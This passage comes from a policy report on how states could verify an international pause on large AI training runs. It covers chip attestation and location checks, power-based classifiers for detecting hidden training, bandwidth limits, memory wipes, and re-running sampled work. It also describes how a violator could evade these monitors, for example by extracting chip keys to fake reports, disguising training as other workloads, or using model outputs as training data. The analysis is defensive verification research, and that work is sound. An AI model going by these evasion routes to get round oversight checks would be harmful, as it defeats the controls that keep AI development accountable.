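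Every unexplained tenth of a millisecond of delay adds 15 km to the radius. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai, but not that a state had moved declared chips from a monitored hall to an unmonitored one across the road, which is the kind of cheating that verifiers of a pause would have to worry about. Cameras would be better at detecting such a move.

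Location checks also assume that only the chip has its key. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem, because anyone who had the key could answer the checks from a permitted place while the chip ran elsewhere.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this. It first announced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers install themselves. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's computers collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia for checking, daily or on demand. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

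On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the software was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips. Even if each of those counted as three H100s, they would make up less than 2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. The software offers attestation only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, even though the H100, from an earlier generation, can also sign reports.

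The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval its backers needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has good prospects, but it was not yet law in early December.

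The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks are feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

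The bill may not lead to timed signals. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these audits need not be a surprise, so an owner could remove the evidence before the auditors came. That seems right, and it applies equally to treaty inspections.

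The bill's most relevant provision for a pause would give the Commerce Department a year to study further measures, including protection against tampering and "workload verification" (checks on what a chip is computing). The department could then make them compulsory within another two years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. But China would learn nothing from the Act about chips in American data centres.

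### Designs that nobody has finished

Engineers would have to build a new way to show what a chip has been doing, such as a signed log of its work. Chips would start only with system software that both sides had approved, and this software would record fingerprints of the code, the data and the model as it changed. Inspectors would compare the log with what the laboratory had declared, and could re-run samples of the logged work on other machines. The laboratory would not have to publish its model, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents.

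Baker and colleagues think that security features on the chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other kind of evidence. They also list a central unsolved problem. Even trustworthy system software has to identify the running code and find the model and data in memory when the owner has deliberately disguised them.

Metering asks less of the chip, which only has to count. Ansari compares three ways to do it:

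- **Use the counters that exist.** The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. This is the cheapest approach and the least secure, because Nvidia made the counters for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware.
- **Scatter small security blocks across the chip.** Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and would shut down the logic around it when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each come to at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion.
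- **Put a second processor between the chip and everything else.** This is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure would watch all the instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip.

Scher and Thiergart describe versions of a FlexHEG that could go beyond counting by saving snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or by controlling which other chips it may exchange data with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A single processor in a box is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats that processor defeats the whole mechanism. Ansari found no published work on how much this design would slow the chip down.

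A meter could prove that a chip had been idle, or had done too little to matter, but a high reading would be normal for any busy data centre. When 10,000 H100s share a run at the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, each does 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes 2.9 days. A chip that spends 2.9 days serving customers at the same speed has the same reading. Inspectors would also have to know which chips had worked together before they could add up the readings for a run.

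A lock based on the same count would have the same weakness. An allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP per chip would stop the forbidden run just as it finished and would also stop the customer service.

| Design | State of development | Estimated lead time | Usable with chips already installed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | On sale | None | Yes, on the H100 and later Nvidia chips |
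| Existing counters | On sale, but not secure | Short, if owners cooperate | Yes |
| Signed logs of work | Research problems unsolved | Years | Only if the chips' own security is good enough |
| Secure counters built into the chip | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to spread | No |
| FlexHEG fitted beside the chip | No working prototype | Under 2 years to design and test one version | Yes |

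Scher and Thiergart made the FlexHEG estimate in November 2024. Ansari's survey of April 2026 still listed all the metering designs, including FlexHEG, as having no working prototype, so the estimated two years of development had evidently not begun in earnest. The longer estimate, which Ansari takes from earlier research, totals five and a half to eight years. Ansari worries that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, and governments would need that concentration to insist on a new design.

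Eight years may be too pessimistic an estimate of how long new chips would take to spread. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would fall to 16% of the total within two years. But many millions of those older chips would still exist, and a violator needs only a few thousand. A treaty would need rules for them. Owners could scrap them, fit external devices to them, or keep them only at sites with permanent inspectors. Baker and colleagues accept that states may have to replace chips that are too insecure.

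### When the owner is the adversary

All these designs may face stronger attacks under a treaty than confidential computing was built to resist. Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine, and its designers assumed limits on what that company would try. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's scheme is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat owns the chip, can keep it in a laboratory for years, and may be a state.

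In 2025 academic researchers showed that an attacker with physical access may not need a state's resources. They placed cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory and broke the protection of secure processors from Intel and AMD, in some cases recovering keys for signing attestation reports. The makers answered, in essence, that they had not designed these products to resist physical attacks. That is a fair answer to a cloud customer, who can choose a reputable provider with good physical security, but it doesn't help a treaty inspector.

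The attacks also matter for Nvidia's chips, which rely on the CPU beside them. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the protected environment on the CPU effectively undermines the AI chip's protection too.

Each chip has its own key, so a state that wanted to fake reports from 10,000 missing chips would need 10,000 keys. If it had to open the chip packages to get them, it would probably ruin many of the chips it hoped to use. A firmware flaw would be far more dangerous, because one method might then work on every chip of that model without damaging any.

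Ansari argues that nobody should expect a chip to withstand a state for ever, and that evidence of tampering is enough. International nuclear inspectors already work this way, putting seals on equipment and treating a broken seal alone as a reason to investigate. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a server enclosure that can't be opened without leaving a mark, together with cameras and unannounced visits.

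Seals only work if someone checks them in time, and monthly visits would be too infrequent when a violation can take three days. An enclosure that erased the chip's key when opened would be better, because the chip would fail its next challenge. Inspectors who sent a challenge every hour would know within the hour that something was wrong, but they would still have to find out whether the cause was a violation or a power cut.

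States could also rely less on the AI chip and more on the network taps and power meters that Baker and colleagues propose. Both sides would examine these devices, and some versions could be fitted to chips already in use, including insecure ones. The owner could still attack such a device, but its designers could put security first because it wouldn't also need to be one of the world's fastest processors.

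### Fear of hidden backdoors

The owner has reasons for suspicion too. A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip that its maker, or the maker's government, could use to spy on the work or shut the chip down. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it thinks would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A treaty lock would be a kind of kill switch, even if both governments had agreed to it. Baker and colleagues would at least require several parties to approve any use of a mechanism that can enforce rules as well as check them.

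Outsiders can't easily tell whether a chip has a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues switched an H100 into its protected mode and scanned its control registers, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what each one does. They may all be for routine management, but a Chinese ministry would have no way to confirm that. An American agency would have the same problem with a Huawei chip.

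How far a signed report can be trusted therefore depends on who made the chip as well as who owns it. For Nvidia chips in China, Washington can probably trust the maker's certificates and only has to worry about tampering by the owner. For Huawei chips in China, the company that issues the keys and reference values answers to the same government as the owner, so it could certify a false report without anyone tampering with the chip. Beijing would have the same worry about Nvidia chips in the United States. Attestation is thus weakest for chips a country makes itself, which for the United States is most of them, by design if not by place of manufacture.

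The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on an open design for the security parts. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for secure processors, as candidates for the guarantee processor in a FlexHEG. The governments would then need to know that the factory had followed the design. Baker and colleagues say that determining whether a scan of a finished chip's layout matches a description of its design is another open research problem.

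Checking a simple monitoring device should be much easier than checking an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Each side could make its own device and install it alongside the other's, so that anyone falsifying the record would have to defeat both devices. Before installation, each side could take apart a random sample of the other's devices.

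## Telling a training run from other computing

A data center's chips may be serving customers, training a small permitted model, or training one far above the limit. Since chips can't yet produce trustworthy signed records of their work, inspectors would have to rely on the electricity the chips draw, the data on their cables and the contents of their memory, or repeat some of the work. They would want to know whether anyone is training a model, how many FLOP the run has used, and whether it is the run the developer declared. A single method can rarely establish all three. A power meter might show within minutes that training is under way, but not whether the run will stop at 10²³ FLOP or at 10²⁵.

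The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things states can verify now or in the near future. Later experiments mostly support this for operators who aren't hiding anything, but the results are mixed for operators who are.

### What the power supply reveals

During training, a site's power consumption rises and falls regularly, about once a second. In each step, thousands of chips work out corrections to the model in unison and then exchange them, and they draw less power while they wait for data. Inference draws power irregularly because customers' requests arrive at random. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly constant industrial load over longer periods, with thousands of chips kept near full power for days or months.

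Programs called classifiers can learn such patterns from labelled examples. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites earlier classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the people running those workloads weren't trying to disguise them. Researchers began testing classifiers against disguised training in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second to distinguish training from other computing. These include power, temperature, memory use and the data moving between the chip and the rest of its machine. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. They also disguised training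 in 20 ways and tested the classifier each time on a disguise it had not seen. It caught 92% on average, but only 43% in the worst case. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips.

The chip's owner controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if some future hardware protects the readings. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not seen before. It detected three of four unfamiliar disguises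 at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the parameters change raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

Every disguise also slowed the training, by between 28% and 69%. A run that takes 2.9 days undisguised would take between 4 and 9.5 days disguised, which would give inspectors more time to notice it.

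Both classifiers need examples of the training they are supposed to catch. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. On one H200 with a small model, this check flagged at least 99.9% of the training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

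The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. Kimpson deliberately left idle time out of some of them. When it was missing altogether, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly on idle chips, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. When it was missing from the examples but present in the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it would have seemed to be working. Running known training in front of the monitor exposed this fault, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of that training. But the same test can miss another fault, in which training has got into the recordings, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording as carefully as the monitoring.

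At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would presumably ignore isolated alarms and look for hundreds of chips changing their behaviour at the same time. Nobody has yet published a test of such a rule on a real cluster.

A meter on the whole building's supply would be much cheaper than 10,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their program follows the once-a-second rhythm even when it drifts, and it caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The best of eight disguises hid training in 73% of the recordings. Over a whole day, the program still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, but it would have missed nearly all the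 others however long the recording. In a small real experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more compute.

| Study | What it measured | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings reported by the chip | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into the chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with the extra rule |
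| Kimpson | Current into the chip | One H200, one small model | At least 99.9% caught | At least 99.9% caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power into the building | Simulation | At least 96% caught per five minutes | 27% caught per five minutes, 87% per day |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because accuracy also counts the harmless work that a classifier correctly did not flag. None of them comes from a real data centre running a large training job. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one because operators do not share such measurements, and they had no measured traces to compare with the inference part of the simulation. They also point out that their program detects a regular schedule, whatever causes it. Processing a large batch of documents can have much the same rhythm as training.

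Power readings are a poor guide to the size of a training run. Inspectors could estimate the size by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and their speed. For 10,000 H100s that gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so three days of power draw with a rhythm like that of training would suggest a breach of the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because several jobs may share the building and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the agreement allows small training runs, as the MIRI draft does, the rhythm is weak evidence that a run broke the limit.

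### Slowing the traffic between racks

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical on chips meant for other work by slowing the connections between them. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of the cables between racks of chips in a data centre at about 400 gigabytes per second. It suggests replacing them with ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes per second, which are 4,000 times slower.

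Training needs the fast cables because the racks have to keep their copies of the model the same. At each step, every rack computes a correction for every parameter, and the racks must combine these corrections before the next step. With 70 billion parameters and two bytes per correction, each rack has 140 gigabytes of corrections to exchange.

| Speed between racks | Time for one exchange of 140 gigabytes | Time for a million exchanges |
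|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes per second | 0.35 seconds | 4 days |
| 100 megabytes per second | 23 minutes | 44 years |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 16 days | 44,000 years |

A million steps is reasonable for the model in the earlier example, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, if each step covers 15 million tokens. The calculation assumes that the racks exchange everything after every step. Developers have methods that exchange far less, so a limit would have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

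Serving text needs hardly any of this capacity. The essay uses the example of Google, which in late 2025 had about three million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is roughly 6,000 tokens, or a little over 20 kilobytes, per second for each rack of 100 H100-equivalents. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second per rack would therefore leave room for ordinary text services, but it would stop a rack from producing video and make it hard to run a model too large for one rack.

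Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising. For example, groups of 128 chips could keep fast connections within the group but have very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors need physical access to the cables, but not to anyone's code or models. The bandwidth limit prevents a hall of 10,000 chips from acting as one machine. That might be enough to enforce a ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, because 128 H100s working on their own would need more than six years to reach that total at the speed used throughout this report. But they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so enforcing the MIRI draft's limit would require much smaller groups.

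To check that a limit holds, inspectors would attach a tap, a device that copies or measures the signal passing through a cable. A tap can also preserve evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would calculate hashes of the passing data and give only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would keep the data, and the hashes would no longer match if the operator altered it. An auditor could therefore ask months later to see what passed through at a particular time.

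Taps on the slow outside connections look fairly easy to build, but taps on the fast cables between chips are harder. The unsolved problems in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* include whether an optical signal is still strong enough after a tap splits it, and whether factories could produce enough taps that can handle the traffic.

### Looking for a second model in memory

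A chip that serves customers has to hold the model it is running. If inspectors know which model that is, they can try to prove that the memory has no room for another. The essay on slowing training describes how such a check could work:

1. The inspectors send the chips a short random number, from which the chips generate a huge amount of random-looking data and store it.
2. The inspectors ask for pieces of the data, chosen at random, and time the replies. Generating a piece afresh takes longer than reading it from memory, so a quick answer indicates that the chip really stored it.
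3. They generate the same pieces on their own machine and compare them.
4. The operator loads the approved model again and goes back to work.

If the data filled the memory, it must have overwritten whatever was there, which is why people call this a memory wipe. The difficulty is confirming that the memory was completely filled. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model occupies 0.005% of that. To rule out a model that small, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99% of the memory, including parts that only the chip's firmware can reach. A frontier model takes up far more space, and training one takes several times more again, because the chips must also store the corrections and their recent history. The check should therefore be much better at excluding a large run than at excluding every small one.

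A wipe only shows what was in memory at that moment. The essay calls for one every few minutes, and each would interrupt the service. A less disruptive method, called proof of memory, leaves the service running and compares how much memory the declared work should need with how much the chips have. The essay's first version called both methods feasible only with reservations. In a later note, its author judged proof of memory "probably workable" and thought prototypes were likely within months.

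### Repeating a sample of the work

None of these methods can show that a run is the one the developer declared. Repeating part of it can, and the idea goes back to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep records of their training so that inspectors could check them against what the chips had done. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed this in the same year into a "proof of training data", a record from which a verifier can confirm which data went into a model. For an ordinary training run the procedure would be roughly this:

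1. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between, and gives the inspectors a hash of each item.
2. Once the hashes are fixed, the inspectors choose some of the intervals, or segments, at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of a chosen segment and repeats the training.
4. The result should match the snapshot from the end of the segment.

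A developer who logged a forbidden run as something else could be caught at the last step, because repeating the logged work would produce a different model. If the record is honest, inspectors can also calculate the size of the run by adding up the FLOP of all its segments.

They don't have to repeat very much. If they re-run a share *p* of all segments, and the violation fills *k* of them, then

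probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.9 days, or 300 segments of about 14 minutes each. If inspectors re-run 1% of the segments, they have a 95% chance of catching the violation, because the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The trusted computer needs about 100 H100s running continuously to do 1% of the site's work.

| Length of a segment | Segments in the run | Detection if inspectors re-run 1% | Share to re-run for 95% detection |
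|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 2.3 hours | 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 14 minutes | 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1.4 minutes | 3,000 | Almost certain | 0.1% |

Shorter segments save the inspectors work, but the developer has to store more snapshots, each of which can take up a terabyte. The inspectors' speed also matters. Even if they repeat segments as fast as the site produces them, the probability of detection is only 78% halfway through the 300 segments.

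The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that the segments are chosen at random, in a way the developer can't predict. This is easy to arrange, but the other two assumptions are harder to meet.

The check depends on a repeated segment giving the same result, but computers round their numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and the check misses any discrepancy within that allowance. For repeated inference, the essay on slowing training puts the unexplained share of output in current prototypes at about 1%.

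The log also has to be complete, because inspectors can't sample work that nobody wrote down. Scher and Thiergart would address this with compute accounting, which means adding up the chip-hours in the log, comparing them with the chip-hours available, and showing that too few are left over for a violation. Which violations remain possible then depends on the margin of error. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by type of work. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company were trying to cheat. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 6% error could hide 600 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit in 48 days, or in five days at a site with 100,000.

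The trusted computer is itself a problem, because the developer has to load its most valuable secrets onto it and the inspectors have to believe its answer. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Taps would provide hashes of the data, and the operator would later load a random sample of that data into a sealed room with no outside connection. Each side would run the security-critical parts on its own simple processors and compare the results, and only an agreed answer, such as "complies", would leave the room. The equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the monitored chips and be ready for use within weeks or months.

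Cryptography may eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given response. Nobody has to see the model or repeat the work. But the proof covers only that response, so inspectors would still have to account for everything else the chips did.

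The first pilots are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building one from network taps and a rack of H200s, and is also working on memory wipes and power analysis, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team is trying to defeat it and will publish both its failures and its successes. Amodo's account gives no detection rates for these projects. The engineering is also behind schedule. *Fides*, an open-source test version of the tap-and-repeat design, reports that Amodo reviewed the 17 pieces of work the design requires and rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

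In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who stresses that he is not an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let states turn the data centres back on. This seems fair, because it is easy to verify that a chip is idle, and the purpose of the methods described here is to let people keep using AI while training stops.

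### When training consists of inference

Most of these methods rely on a difference between training and inference, and that difference is shrinking. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If the developer trained on every attempt, inference would make up a quarter of the total. Developers often find that the model can learn little from most attempts. If they train on one in twenty, they use 40 FLOP for inference for every six for training, and inference makes up 87% of the total.

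A developer may have an existing model write millions of worked solutions or practice problems to train its successor, and that work is entirely inference. Ansari warns that the line between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary".

Suppose inspectors are monitoring a site that has promised to run only inference, and any training on the outputs happens elsewhere. The methods would then show them the following.

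| Method | Attempts by a model still in training | Training data written by an approved model |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Probably looks like ordinary service | Looks like ordinary service |
| Bandwidth limit | Lets the text through, but delays each new version of the model on its way in | Lets the text through |
| Memory check | Finds a model that nobody approved, if the check is thorough and frequent | Finds only the approved model |
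| Repeated outputs | Don't match the approved model | Match |

Reinforcement learning leaves some traces because it keeps changing the model, which soon differs from the one that inspectors approved. Checks on memory and outputs are designed to detect that difference, but the essay on slowing training considers current prototypes too loose. It argues that training would slow substantially if inspectors could do any one of three things: account for more than 95% of the computing, wipe the memory every few minutes, or cut the unexplained share of the output to below 0.01%. The slowdown would last at least until somebody developed better training methods, which the essay guesses would take a year or more without much help from AI. As of December 2026, it is a large assumption that AI would not help much.

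The right-hand column is harder for inspectors to check. When an approved model writes training data, the chips do the same work as when it answers a customer, so inspectors can't tell the two apart by measuring the chips. The only difference is what someone does with the text afterwards. Inspectors could use the taps' hashes to demand a sample of the text and see who received it, but a page of solved mathematics problems might be for a student or for a training set. The parties to a pause would have to decide whether to allow such work, and a ban would be hard to enforce unless inspectors could also find the training that used the data.

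A related dispute is whether to build inference-only verification first. This would establish that the monitored chips run approved models and do nothing else. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in doing this first, but thinks it would be a mistake to stake nearly everything on it. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. Lui accepts that this is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Inference-only checks would be enough for a total ban on training, but not for the MIRI draft, which permits monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would need the logs and the re-running to establish the size and identity of any such run.

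### Combining the checks

No single method has to be perfect if inspectors use several. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers so that each, when fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. Even if each layer missed half of all violations, only about 1.6% (0.5⁶) would escape all six, provided the layers failed independently.

The 1.6% probability of escape assumes that the six layers fail independently. If there is a 10% chance that one hidden weakness defeats all six at once, the probability rises to about 11%, and adding a seventh or eighth layer would barely reduce it. Layers could share a weakness in several ways. An incomplete list of data centres leaves the missing ones without any chip-based checks, taps or sensors. The same team of inspectors may install both the taps and the power meters, or two methods may rely on the same log. Baker and colleagues call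 their layers "largely independent", which is probably right for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for two devices in the same rack.

False alarms also add up. If each of six layers raises one at a given site in 1% of months, the site will have at least one in about 6% of months, and a thousand sites will need some 60 investigations a month. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* identifies a diplomatic danger in failed matches, which may be due to cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray, with no way to tell which from the data. The agreement won't last long if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but if they accept every excuse, a cheat can always claim that the equipment failed. The draft proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a definite answer.

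Using approved models to make training data gets past every check on the chips at once. Checks that rely on people could still catch it, because an engineer who prepares a training set usually knows what it is for and could tell an inspector.

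## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a capability needs

Even if inspectors could prove that no training run anywhere had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, models might still be improving, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

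Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability with the methods of a given date. "Methods" here includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If a capability took 3 × 10²³ FLOP last year and takes 10²³ this year, efficiency has tripled. Researchers combine efficiency and the size of a run into one quantity:

effective compute = actual compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

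If a training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty that caps FLOP limits actual compute, but effective compute can still rise as methods become more efficient.

### How fast the requirement falls

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reach it, and measure how fast their training compute falls over time. Few models with known compute reach any one level, so the results are noisy. Epoch AI mentions one estimate of 30,000-fold a year, which is implausibly high.

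The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using hundreds of results from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a better model has a lower one. Their equation was, in essence:

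loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more each year, and fitted the growth rates to the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

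The result is now mainly of historical interest. Its method, like those of later estimates, has the weakness of assuming that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI reports an objection by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

More recent estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss has recently fallen by somewhat less than threefold a year, partly because companies had shifted their focus from loss to performance on actual tasks. Epoch AI estimates the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability, including gains from post-training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and it admits that the evidence is shoddy.

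In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training data for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute required twelvefold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A treaty that banned new algorithms but ignored data would leave the larger source of these gains unrestricted.

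### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it used to in three and a half years.

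Loss depends on effective compute, so OpenAI could have achieved this fall in loss with larger training runs, better methods or both. Separating the two effects requires knowing each model's training compute as well as its loss. The bend in the line does suggest that effective compute has been growing faster, since steady exponential growth would normally make loss fall more and more slowly.

How much of this was efficiency is disputed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and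 a larger stock of chips almost at once. If that is right, the parties to a pause would still have reason to worry, because better methods can accumulate for two years before they appear in any model.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the early scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no such bend. Replying with Anthropic's own loss curve, Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. So a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss curve does not mean that the compute a capability requires is falling seven times as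 fast.

### What a fixed limit allows after a few years

If the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed limit becomes looser by the same factor:

equivalent limit after *t* years = original limit × *r*ᵗ

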